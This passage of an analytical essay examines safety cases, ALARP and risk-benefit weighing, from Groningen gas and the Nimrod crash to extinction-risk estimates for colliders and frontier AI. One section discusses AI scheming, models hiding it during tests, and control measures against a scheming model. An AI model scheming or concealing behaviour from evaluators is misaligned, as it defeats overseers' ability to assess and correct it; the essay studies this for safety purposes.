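The Dutch government ended gas production at the Groningen field because of its risk, after years of trying to make it safer. The field, once the largest in Europe, began producing in 1963. Its operator, NAM, belonged to Shell and ExxonMobil, but most of the income went to the Dutch state, about €363 billion according to a later parliamentary inquiry.

Extracting the gas compacted the ground, which caused small, shallow earthquakes. In August 2012, one of magnitude 3.6 struck near the village of Huizinge. In January 2013, the state mining regulator advised the government to cut production as fast and as far as realistically possible. The economic affairs minister, Henk Kamp, commissioned more studies first. Production rose to about 54 billion cubic metres that year, the highest in decades.

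Over the next few years the government lowered the cap on production several times and began a programme to strengthen houses. This was close to the ALARP approach, since the government kept the field open and looked for ways to make it less dangerous. Ministers weighed residents' safety against public revenue and the need for gas. Most Dutch homes, and many in neighbouring countries, had boilers that could burn only gas of Groningen quality.

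In November 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled the minister's latest decision on gas production. It found that he had not adequately justified the amount he allowed and had not properly considered possible ways of reducing demand as alternatives.

Another strong earthquake followed in January 2018. In March, Kamp's successor, Eric Wiebes, announced that production would end by 2030 to remove the cause of the earthquakes instead of relying on stronger houses. The government later brought the date forward, and it did not return to large-scale production when gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Regular production stopped in October 2023, and a law closed the field permanently in April 2024.

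The parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2023 that the authorities and companies had for years put money and gas supply ahead of the people of Groningen. One reason may be that the same ministry was responsible for both gas revenue and mining safety. The British justification rules prohibit this kind of overlap.

The earthquakes had damaged tens of thousands of buildings but had not directly killed anyone, so the decision can't have rested on a count of deaths alone. Fear, damaged homes and lost trust also mattered. Closure had also become cheaper, because most of the gas was gone and the government could convert imported gas for Dutch boilers. Closing the field still left more than 400 billion cubic metres of gas in the ground. HSE's rule doesn't let a company count gas as lost when production stops temporarily, but a permanent closure does give the gas up. The Dutch government accepted that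 loss only after half a century of income from the field.

### Waiting to find out more

A company that delays development, rather than abandoning it, can still go ahead later, when it may know more about the risk.

Suppose a company is considering a plant that would run for 25 years, with a risk worth either £20,000 or £80,000 a year. The two are equally likely, so the average is £50,000. A one-year study would show which is right. If the company waits for it, the plant can run for only 24 years. The table gives the expected net benefit over the whole period, without discounting and before paying for the study:

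| Other net benefits per year | Build now | Never build | Wait a year, then build if worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | −£250,000 | £0 | £240,000 |
| £60,000 | £250,000 | £0 | £480,000 |
| £100,000 | £1,250,000 | £0 | £1,200,000 |

In the first row, the plant looks like a bad idea, but there is an even chance that it is a good one, so rejecting it permanently could mean losing a worthwhile plant. In the second row, the plant would pass the justification test today, since its benefits exceed its average risk. Waiting is still worth £230,000 more than building now, because the study may show that the plant would do more harm than good. A comparison of building with never building would leave out the value of waiting.

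Waiting is a mistake in the last row because the plant is worth building whichever estimate is right, so the study can't change the decision and the delay costs £50,000. Waiting a year also achieves nothing if nobody does the study, and it may be worth less if a rival would go ahead anyway.

NAM went on producing gas during Kamp's year of studies in Groningen, so the residents bore the risk of the delay. When an activity is already under way, "wait for more evidence" can mean pausing it or carrying on, and the choice between them needs its own justification.

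### Comparing a new model with existing practice

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, apply this kind of reasoning to engineers who want to use machine learning for safety-critical work. They define the risk of using a model as its expected impact:

R = Σ Pr(s) × Pr(o | s) × I(s, o)

Here, s is the true situation, o is the model's output, and I is the impact of acting on that output in that situation. The sum covers every combination of situation and output. Benefits count as negative impacts, so a helpful model has a lower R. The engineer calculates R for each option, including the present way of working, and chooses the option with the lowest R.

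Their example is a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They compare an inspector, a fully automated system, and a hybrid in which the inspector sees only the images that the model marks as showing the more serious defects. The inspector costs £350 per image and is assumed, for simplicity, never to make a mistake. The automated options are cheaper for sound welds, but they sometimes miss a defect, and a failed weld can be very expensive.

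If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the hybrid costs less than the inspector only when at least about 84.5% of welds are sound. The cost figures imply that with 90% sound welds, the hybrid costs about £391 per image and the inspector £500. With 70%, the hybrid costs about £1,086 and the inspector £800. In that case the company shouldn't adopt the model, however carefully its developers have reduced its errors.

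The same method estimates the monetary value of further testing. For 100 images of welds with one serious defect, where the options cost about the same, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107. For sound welds, it would be worth nothing because no test result would change the choice.

Di Francesco and colleagues include the option of not proceeding, but only for the model, where the alternative is to inspect the welds by hand. They don't consider whether to build the pipeline. They also stop testing when it costs more than it is worth, which gives costs and benefits equal weight. They call this ALARP, but HSE's standard is stricter.

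### Putting benefits into the safety case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the University of York, proposes that the safety case itself cover benefits. Its "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument has several layers. Technical claims about an AI model support claims about the system that uses it, such as a vehicle or a hospital procedure, and those claims support an ethical argument at the top.

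The ethical argument adapts an earlier York proposal, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). Under that proposal, developers draw up one matrix of benefits, another of residual risks and a third of constraints on people's autonomy. They then have to argue that all three are distributed equitably across everyone affected, and show that nobody is in an unacceptable position, such as bearing risk without getting any benefit.

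The 500 neighbours of the chemical plant would be in exactly that position, and the matrices would make it obvious. But even if the neighbours were also the plant's owners and customers, with equal shares in everything, they would still be £10,000 a year worse off, although the distribution would be fair. The York argument might also identify this loss, because it requires the developer to show that the system does no unjustified harm, and Habli and colleagues say that decisions about acceptable risk often depend on comparing risks with benefits. They acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements. Directly comparing using the system with not using it would be a useful method to add.

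The developer would also write the ethical argument about its own product. The British justification rules assign that judgement to someone else, which is safer when the developer has a lot to gain.

### Starting before deployment

Feakins, Habli and colleagues argue that most safety cases for frontier AI begin too late. Researchers have concentrated on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, but by then the developer has chosen its architecture, training data and training methods. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft passed their tests.

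They want managers to consider the risks of a new architecture before developing it. Their example is a model that performs better but whose step-by-step reasoning is harder for people to follow. Before training, a developer could decide not to build such a model, or could change the training data so that a model learns less about biological weapons. At deployment, the developer can usually only add safeguards or decide not to release the model.

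The comparison with not proceeding also depends on when it is made. Suppose a model costs £100 million to train, would bring society £150 million of benefits and carries a risk valued at £80 million. Before training, the project has a net value of −£30 million, so the developer shouldn't start. After training, the £100 million has already been spent, and releasing the model is worth £70 million more than shelving it. A safety case that begins at deployment can therefore support releasing a model that the developer shouldn't have trained.

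Clymer and colleagues have said that their framework could extend to decisions about whether to continue training, and Hilton and colleagues have discussed a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues, who criticise both groups, object that separate cases don't account for how much the stages affect one another. Evidence is also weaker before training because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. A developer would have to rely on forecasts and on tests of earlier models, and update the case as training went on.

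Starting earlier would not be enough by itself. Feakins and colleagues also rely on ALARP, and accept that a developer might deploy a system once the effort of reducing risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. A developer could apply that test from the first day of a project and never ask whether the project was worth its residual risk. To answer that question, its safety case would need a separate claim that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, with evidence for both the benefits and the risk.

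## Whether the weighing works for catastrophic and poorly understood risks

It is hard to argue that a model's benefits outweigh its remaining risk if that risk includes human extinction. In a short passage on risk assessment, Feakins and colleagues write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases the problem because the developer may still deploy without taking grossly disproportionate precautions.

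### Infinite harm and very large harm

If the severity really is infinite, ALARP doesn't limit the precautions a developer must take. Suppose an extra month of testing costs £100 million and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. A trillionth of an infinite harm is still infinite, so the cost can't be disproportionate to the benefit, whatever the disproportion factor. The same is true of any precaution that lowers the probability at all, so the developer would have to take every one, including not building the model.

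Infinite severity also makes it impossible to rank precautions by their value, because removing half the risk and removing a billionth of it are both worth an infinite amount. It doesn't always favour stopping development either, because humanity could also die out without advanced AI, perhaps in a pandemic that AI would have helped to prevent. The expected harm is then infinite whether or not the developer stops, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either option. The developer could instead pick the option with the lowest probability of extinction. That rule is coherent, but it ignores every other objective instead of weighing them against the risk.

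Feakins and colleagues may only mean that the harm is too large for an ordinary risk assessment. The test works again if the harm has a finite value. At £2 million per death prevented, preventing the deaths of 8 billion people is worth £16,000 trillion. A developer that weighs cost and safety equally should pay £1 billion for a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 16 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, it may refuse the measure only if the reduction is smaller than 1 in 160 million. If stopping the project counts as a measure, and the project is worth £1 trillion to the developer, the same factor requires the developer to stop when doing so would lower the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 160,000.

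The paradox is gone, but the answer now depends on probabilities much smaller than anyone can estimate for AI. The £2 million figure is also doubtful here, because it comes from what people would pay to remove risks of a few in 100,000. Applied to a 1% risk of extinction, it implies that each person on Earth would pay £20,000 to remove the risk, which is more than many people earn in several years.

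### Expected deaths from a particle collider

Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), physicists had to assess a very small probability that it would destroy the Earth. The worry was that colliding gold nuclei might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also had evidence from nature, since cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and would have destroyed stars if strangelets were dangerous. Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was less than 1 in 50 million.

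They called this bound safe and stringent. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, disagreed. With 6 billion people alive at the time, the expected number of deaths at that bound is:

6,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 120

Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. On standard assumptions about risk aversion, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people.

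The 120 is an upper limit. The true risk could be zero, and Kent accepted that it was zero if current theory was right. But someone who relies on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

Another group of physicists, who reviewed the danger for Brookhaven, had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such comments after criticism from Kent. In their revised paper they did not judge what bound would be acceptable, though their most cautious figure, 1 in 100,000, still allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. As Kent understood it, the American government had authorised the collider partly because of the original version.

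Kent based an acceptable bound on British policy on radioactive waste, which allowed at most a 1 in a million yearly chance of an event that would typically kill about five people. Killing everyone is about a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require the yearly chance of catastrophe to be well below 1 in 10^15. Kent also estimated that 10^17 people might live in the future if humanity lasts as long as the Earth. Counting them lowers the bound by another factor of ten million, to 1 in 10^22.

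Kent partly accepts the objection that this leaves out the benefits of the research, since a discovery could one day save many lives. But he argues that benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible. He also considers the "asteroid test", which would allow any artificial risk smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. He sympathises with those who reject the test, because one danger is no reason to accept another that people could easily avoid.

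Kent's recommendation about procedure does not depend on the waste policy behind his figures, which might be too strict. He wants people, including experts with no stake in the experiment, to agree on acceptable bounds before anyone proposes it. That would prevent scientists from calculating a bound first and then deciding that it is acceptable.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculation that gives a tiny probability may also contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

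P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. The argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a more careful calculation within the same argument would barely change the estimate.

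A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all received the scrutiny given to the leading ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. A flaw can be a wrong theory, a model that leaves something out, or an arithmetic mistake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, expected at most 8 megatons but got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

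The collider arguments had flaws too. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined one physicist's reasons for thinking that colliders of the time could not make black holes. The strangelet calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument from the Earth's survival. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, anyone alive to examine the evidence would be on a planet that survived. They corrected for this and still found a risk below 1 in a trillion a year, which shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

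The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. If a proof that a bridge will stand has a flaw, the bridge may still stand, but engineers have to rely on whatever else they know about it. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody really knows this number for colliders. They don't think this is a reason to avoid every action, because dropping a pencil, for example, has no plausible way of destroying the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

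A second argument strengthens a safety case if it is independent of the first. One study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would evaporate. If they didn't, they would also be unable to lose their electric charge, and natural black holes of the same kind would already have done visible damage. If that was wrong too, either they would grow too slowly to matter or astronomers would have seen similar ones destroying dense stars. All three arguments would have to fail for the black holes to be dangerous.

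The same formula applies to AI, with larger numbers. Suppose a developer estimates in its safety case that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, roughly 50 times the developer's estimate. A second, equally good and independent argument would reduce it to about 0.06%. But two arguments are not independent if both rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in use as in tests.

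This affects which safeguards are worth adding. With only the first argument, a safeguard that halves the 1 in 10,000 lowers the full risk by 0.0045 percentage points. One that still works if the safety case is wrong, and halves the 5%, lowers the full risk by 0.25 points, more than 50 times as much. An ALARP calculation that assumes the safety case is correct would assign almost no value to the second safeguard.

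### Growth against extinction

Advanced AI might bring benefits far greater than those of a collider. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction those benefits could justify. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure he says he made up.

He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gained from growth, so people should use the AI. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels out the 10% gain.

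When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, they shouldn't use it at all with either value of γ, because the risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption and growth adds only 10%.

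Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because people are already fairly close to the ceiling. Halving the death rate raises it a great deal, because a longer life is worth much more than more wealth to someone who is already rich.

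If γ, the measure of risk aversion, is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. The J-value would have the same problem in such a case, since Thomas's figure for risk aversion in Britain is about 0.9. But the method is meant for small changes in risk, where this problem doesn't arise.

All the acceptable risks in the table are far above the 1 in 10,000 a year that HSE allows for members of the public. One reason is that Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because all future generations would live longer too.

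Jones compares using AI with not using it, and leaves out safety research and waiting. He acknowledges that delaying until the risk has fallen may be best. A forum post by Houlden, also called *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model and calculates optimal pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the original code had an error and had missed the best solutions. He said that with the corrected code, pausing is optimal in some cases. Ord and colleagues warn about this kind of error, in which a mistake in a few lines of code affects the answer to whether to pause.

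### The cost of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers the option of waiting. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

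(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%.

He then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances. He usually favors waiting a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. In many cases he would develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers should learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. Discounting the future tends to lengthen the delay, but can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

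The harm of delay is the chance of dying while waiting. Bostrom's models set this chance at a constant 1 in 40 per year, so waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers a 20% risk of catastrophe to about 18%. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population each year, because most people are not close to death. At that rate, lowering the risk to about 19.5% would be enough. Bostrom's simplification therefore makes short delays look more harmful than they are.

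The most important assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people alive now count. Counting Kent's 10^17 future people would reverse the result, because even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would then justify a very long wait. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that counting only people alive now is the correct moral stance, though it might be part of one. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent.

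The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, which a developer can't get from everyone it puts at risk. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ. Someone who is old or seriously ill has more to gain from an early launch than someone who is young and healthy. Adding up life expectancy doesn't settle whether people who are old or ill may impose the risk on those who are young and healthy.

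### How far evidence could rule out scheming

Jones and Bostrom choose their probabilities to see what follows from them, but a developer writing a safety case has to estimate the probabilities for a real system. Scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own aims, is one of the hardest dangers to estimate. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A model that schemes might hide it during tests, so a low rate in tests is weaker evidence than it looks.

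The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism of safety cases Feakins and colleagues discuss, has considered whether companies could make a high-assurance safety case for AI that can outperform top human experts and is built within about four years. As a standard for such a case, he suggests a total chance of existential catastrophe of no more than 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He thinks companies have less than a 20% chance of being able to make one.

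Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that evidence from the model's architecture, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models would all be encouraging. Even then, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that the model is scheming only to around 3%. The developer would still have to reduce the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. It might do so by showing that it could keep control of the AI even if the AI was scheming, but Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold improvement of this kind is infeasible without making the company uncompetitive. The company would also have to prevent the most capable governments from stealing the model, which he thinks no company is likely to manage in time.

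These are one person's judgements, and Greenblatt says the results depend heavily on the starting point, so someone who starts with a lower estimate of scheming will end with a lower one. They still illustrate a difficulty, which is that a model can be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Even if there is an 80% chance that scheming is not a problem, the developer may be unable to tell whether it is one.

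Greenblatt accepts a version of the marginal-risk argument and thinks that a notably responsible company could often do more good by continuing, even without a high-assurance case. His 0.25% standard is much weaker than Kent's. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 0.25% risk would amount to 20 million expected deaths.

### The numbers missing from safety frameworks

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticises developers for not making such estimates at all. It reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, published the essay, but the three writers speak only for themselves.

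A bridge's builders know roughly how bad a failure could be, because a collapse can't kill a billion people. Frontier AI developers have no such limit, so they face something close to the problem of infinite severity. Yet none of the five frameworks stated an acceptable level of residual risk as a number or gave a way to calculate the actual level. They also made little allowance for dangers nobody had thought of, or for tests that fail to detect a dangerous ability.

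Anthropic, for example, promised in its framework to make a compelling case that it had not left out any substantial threat. It also acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because it didn't yet understand the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a low estimate of the risk would be a good reason to leave it out, but that not understanding it is a reason to be more careful. In Ord and colleagues' terms, Anthropic did not account for the chance that its argument was wrong.

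Collman and colleagues want each developer to publish its estimate of the total risk, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests might miss a danger, and how much residual risk it will accept. These can be guesses, provided the developer explains and updates them.

A guess can also give a false impression of knowledge. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying humanity had been more than three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Kent found no such estimate in the scientific analysis, and Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, suggested Compton had made the number up. But because Compton gave a number instead of only saying the tests were safe enough, other people could check it and ask whether they would have accepted the same risk.

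Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence with current knowledge, so they expect honest risk estimates to look bad. Their criticism doesn't depend on that belief, since a developer that thinks the risk is tiny should find it easier to publish an estimate. Some of the frameworks have changed since the review. Anthropic's risk reports should make its reasoning easier to criticise, even where they contain few numbers.

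### What weak evidence can still do

Safety tests can improve a launch decision even when they can't establish that a system is safe. Bostrom models a series of tests in which a system's chance of failing each one equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk fails four out of five tests on average, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still raise the expected value because the developer can launch earlier when the results are good and wait longer when they are bad.

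Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5% risk or an 80% risk, so the average is 42.5%. One failed test raises the estimate to about 76%, and one pass lowers it to 18%. After three passes in a row, it is less than 6%. A developer with these results will make much better decisions than one with no tests. But repeating the tests can't lower the estimate below 5%, because they only show which of the two risks the system has, so the developer has to make the system safer to go lower.

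Rough estimates of severity are also good enough for some comparisons. If two safeguards cost the same and protect against the same catastrophe, the developer should buy the one that removes more of the risk, whether extinction is counted as a loss of £16,000 trillion or a thousand times as much. The developer needs to know the severity only when deciding how much to spend in total.

Both Bostrom and Greenblatt stress that the tests are useful only if someone is prepared to act on them. Greenblatt worries that some researchers are designing safety-case tests that wouldn't change a company's plans even if the results were bad. Feakins and colleagues propose in reply that the safety case start earlier, but this helps only if the developer is willing to change the design, or to stop, when the evidence calls for it.

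Weak evidence is much less useful to a developer that wants to refuse a precaution. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer could turn down the £1 billion measure only by showing that it lowers the chance of extinction by less than 1 in 160 million, and no test of an AI system is nearly that precise. If frontier AI were subject to a law like the 1974 Act, the developer would have the burden of proof and would struggle to justify refusing any measure that might plausibly make extinction less likely.

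## Whether safety cases have held back projects in practice

The burden of proof protects people only if someone checks whether the duty holder has met it. In 2005 the Ministry of Defence finished a safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, but nobody properly checked whether it met that burden. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

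Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the accident's wider causes for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented it.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The danger built up over 20 years, according to the Review's executive summary, which a training company reproduces as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969. The manufacturer's successor, British Aerospace, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Fuel could then collect next to a very hot pipe. On XV230, fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling.

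From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. The manufacturer, by then called BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the ministry did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Nimrod Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

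BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard that later destroyed XV230 was in both groups. When BAE handed over its work, it deliberately did not tell the ministry how much remained unfinished. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully and rated the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ gave its approval without reading any of BAE's reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the work and very few of them knew the safety case existed.

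Haddon-Cave puts much of this down to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence of safety than people thought. If the fleet had a 1 in 50 chance each year of losing an aircraft to this fault, it would still have a 55% chance of no such loss in 30 years. The full combination of hot ducts and refuelling equipment had existed for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began, and the chance of no loss over 12 years would be 78%.

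The £400,000 was a reasonable amount to spend. At the 2009 value of £1.59 million per death prevented, preventing 14 deaths is worth about £22 million, so the work would have justified its cost if it had about a 2% chance of preventing this one accident. Haddon-Cave considered military safety cases poor value because the money mostly bought long documents in which consultants declared equipment safe when it wasn't.

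The Nimrod project team belonged to an organisation that was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. The team gave up nothing by accepting the safety case, while rejecting it could have meant repairing or grounding a fleet that was already flying over war zones. Both the team and QinetiQ could have said no, but they would have been asking the ministry to reverse its decision to fly the Nimrod, which was by then more than 30 years old.

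Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, calls one common trap the "apologetic safety case". Its writers avoid uncomfortable facts about a system already in production, so that the developers don't have to consider a redesign they can't afford. An honest safety case can become more expensive the later a company writes it, because it may show that the system needs a redesign.

### The call to ground the fleet

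In May 2008 the coroner at the inquest, Andrew Walker, said that the Nimrod fleet should not fly until its risks were as low as reasonably practicable. Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* points out that he could not compel the government to act. The armed forces minister, Bob Ainsworth, refused to ground the aircraft. *Nimrod Plane Crash*, a page by the families' lawyers, Irwin Mitchell, quotes the brother of one of the dead men calling the decision an insult to all the families.

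Haddon-Cave thought Walker had misunderstood ALARP, and evidence at the inquest suggests how. In an unofficial transcript on a pilots' forum, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a group captain says he is working towards an aircraft that is "tolerably safe and ALARP", and that these are different standards. A risk can be below the tolerability limit without being ALARP. The duty holder must then reduce it further, but the ALARP test doesn't determine whether the aircraft may fly in the meantime.

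Walker's question was still a good one. Grounding the fleet until the repairs were finished would have removed the risk completely, but it would also have stopped the missions. Ainsworth answered, in a statement carried by DefenceTalk, that the Nimrod was saving lives in operational theatres every day. Whether that justified the risk of flying depends on how many lives the missions saved and how likely another fire was.

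Ainsworth also said that the Chief of the Air Staff had confirmed the aircraft were airworthy. The families had reason to doubt this, because the ministry had already rated a fatal hazard as tolerable. But Haddon-Cave saw no need for an interim report, which he would have issued if his own investigation had found an immediate danger to crews.

### Whether arguing for safety hides danger

Leveson thinks that part of the fault lies in the task of showing that a system is safe. In a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification, she argued that people given this task will focus on evidence of safety and interpret doubtful evidence in the system's favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in traditional hazard analysis.

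The Nimrod case seems to support her view. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the Review found that the people doing the work had to use old documents to show that the aircraft was safe, and were not looking for gaps. Haddon-Cave lists "self-fulfilling" arguments among a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases. He gives the same warning about Goal Structured Notation, in which a diagram starts with the claim that the system is safe and everything below is there to support it.

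But BAE's staff did find the fire hazard, and they listed it and left it open. Confirmation bias may explain why the ministry's team was content to rate the hazard as tolerable, but not why BAE concealed how much work remained or why QinetiQ approved reports it hadn't read. People who had to show that the aircraft was dangerous could also have concealed unfinished work or approved reports without reading them.

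Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he recommended that the military keep them. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with help from front-line crews and engineers, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid similarly suggested arguing that the risks are controlled instead of that the system is safe.

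Another defence of safety cases is that they make the argument for safety explicit, so critics can challenge it. In lecture slides from 2011, Kelly notes that developers know more about their products than regulators do, and that a reader can't easily judge whether evidence is complete when the argument connecting it is implicit. An engineer who has to write down why two relief valves are enough also has to state the assumption that they won't both stick for the same reason, which a reviewer can then challenge. But Kelly says that safety work needs one person to develop the case and another to criticise it, and that the critic is too often missing.

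This is a better answer to Leveson than renaming the safety case a "risk case", whose writers may be just as keen to reach the conclusion their employer wants. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations. Yet the military's later manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term "safety case", though it includes a chapter on common pitfalls, drawn partly from Nimrod.

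Witnesses described similar pitfalls in the rail industry years before the Nimrod was lost. They told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that railway safety cases had become bureaucratic, that companies relied on outside consultants to write them, and that auditors focused on paper trails. A former railway inspector said auditors seldom asked the vital question of whether the safety case was adequate.

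### The record offshore after Piper Alpha

Cullen had done more than anyone to spread safety cases beyond the nuclear industry. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. Cullen led the inquiry and recommended a safety case for every offshore installation. Under regulations made in 1992, nobody could operate an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

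No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 38 years since. Piper Alpha happened in 1988, 21 years after Britain began producing gas offshore. If such disasters happened once every 21 years on average, the chance of going the next 38 years without another would be only about one in six. This suggests that platforms have become safer, though a rate based on a single disaster is very rough.

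The evidence that safety cases caused the improvement in offshore safety is much weaker. After Piper Alpha, operators also had to fit valves that shut off pipelines in an emergency. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to HSE from the Department of Energy, which had an interest in producing oil. Any of these changes, or the memory of the 167 deaths, could account for the improvement.

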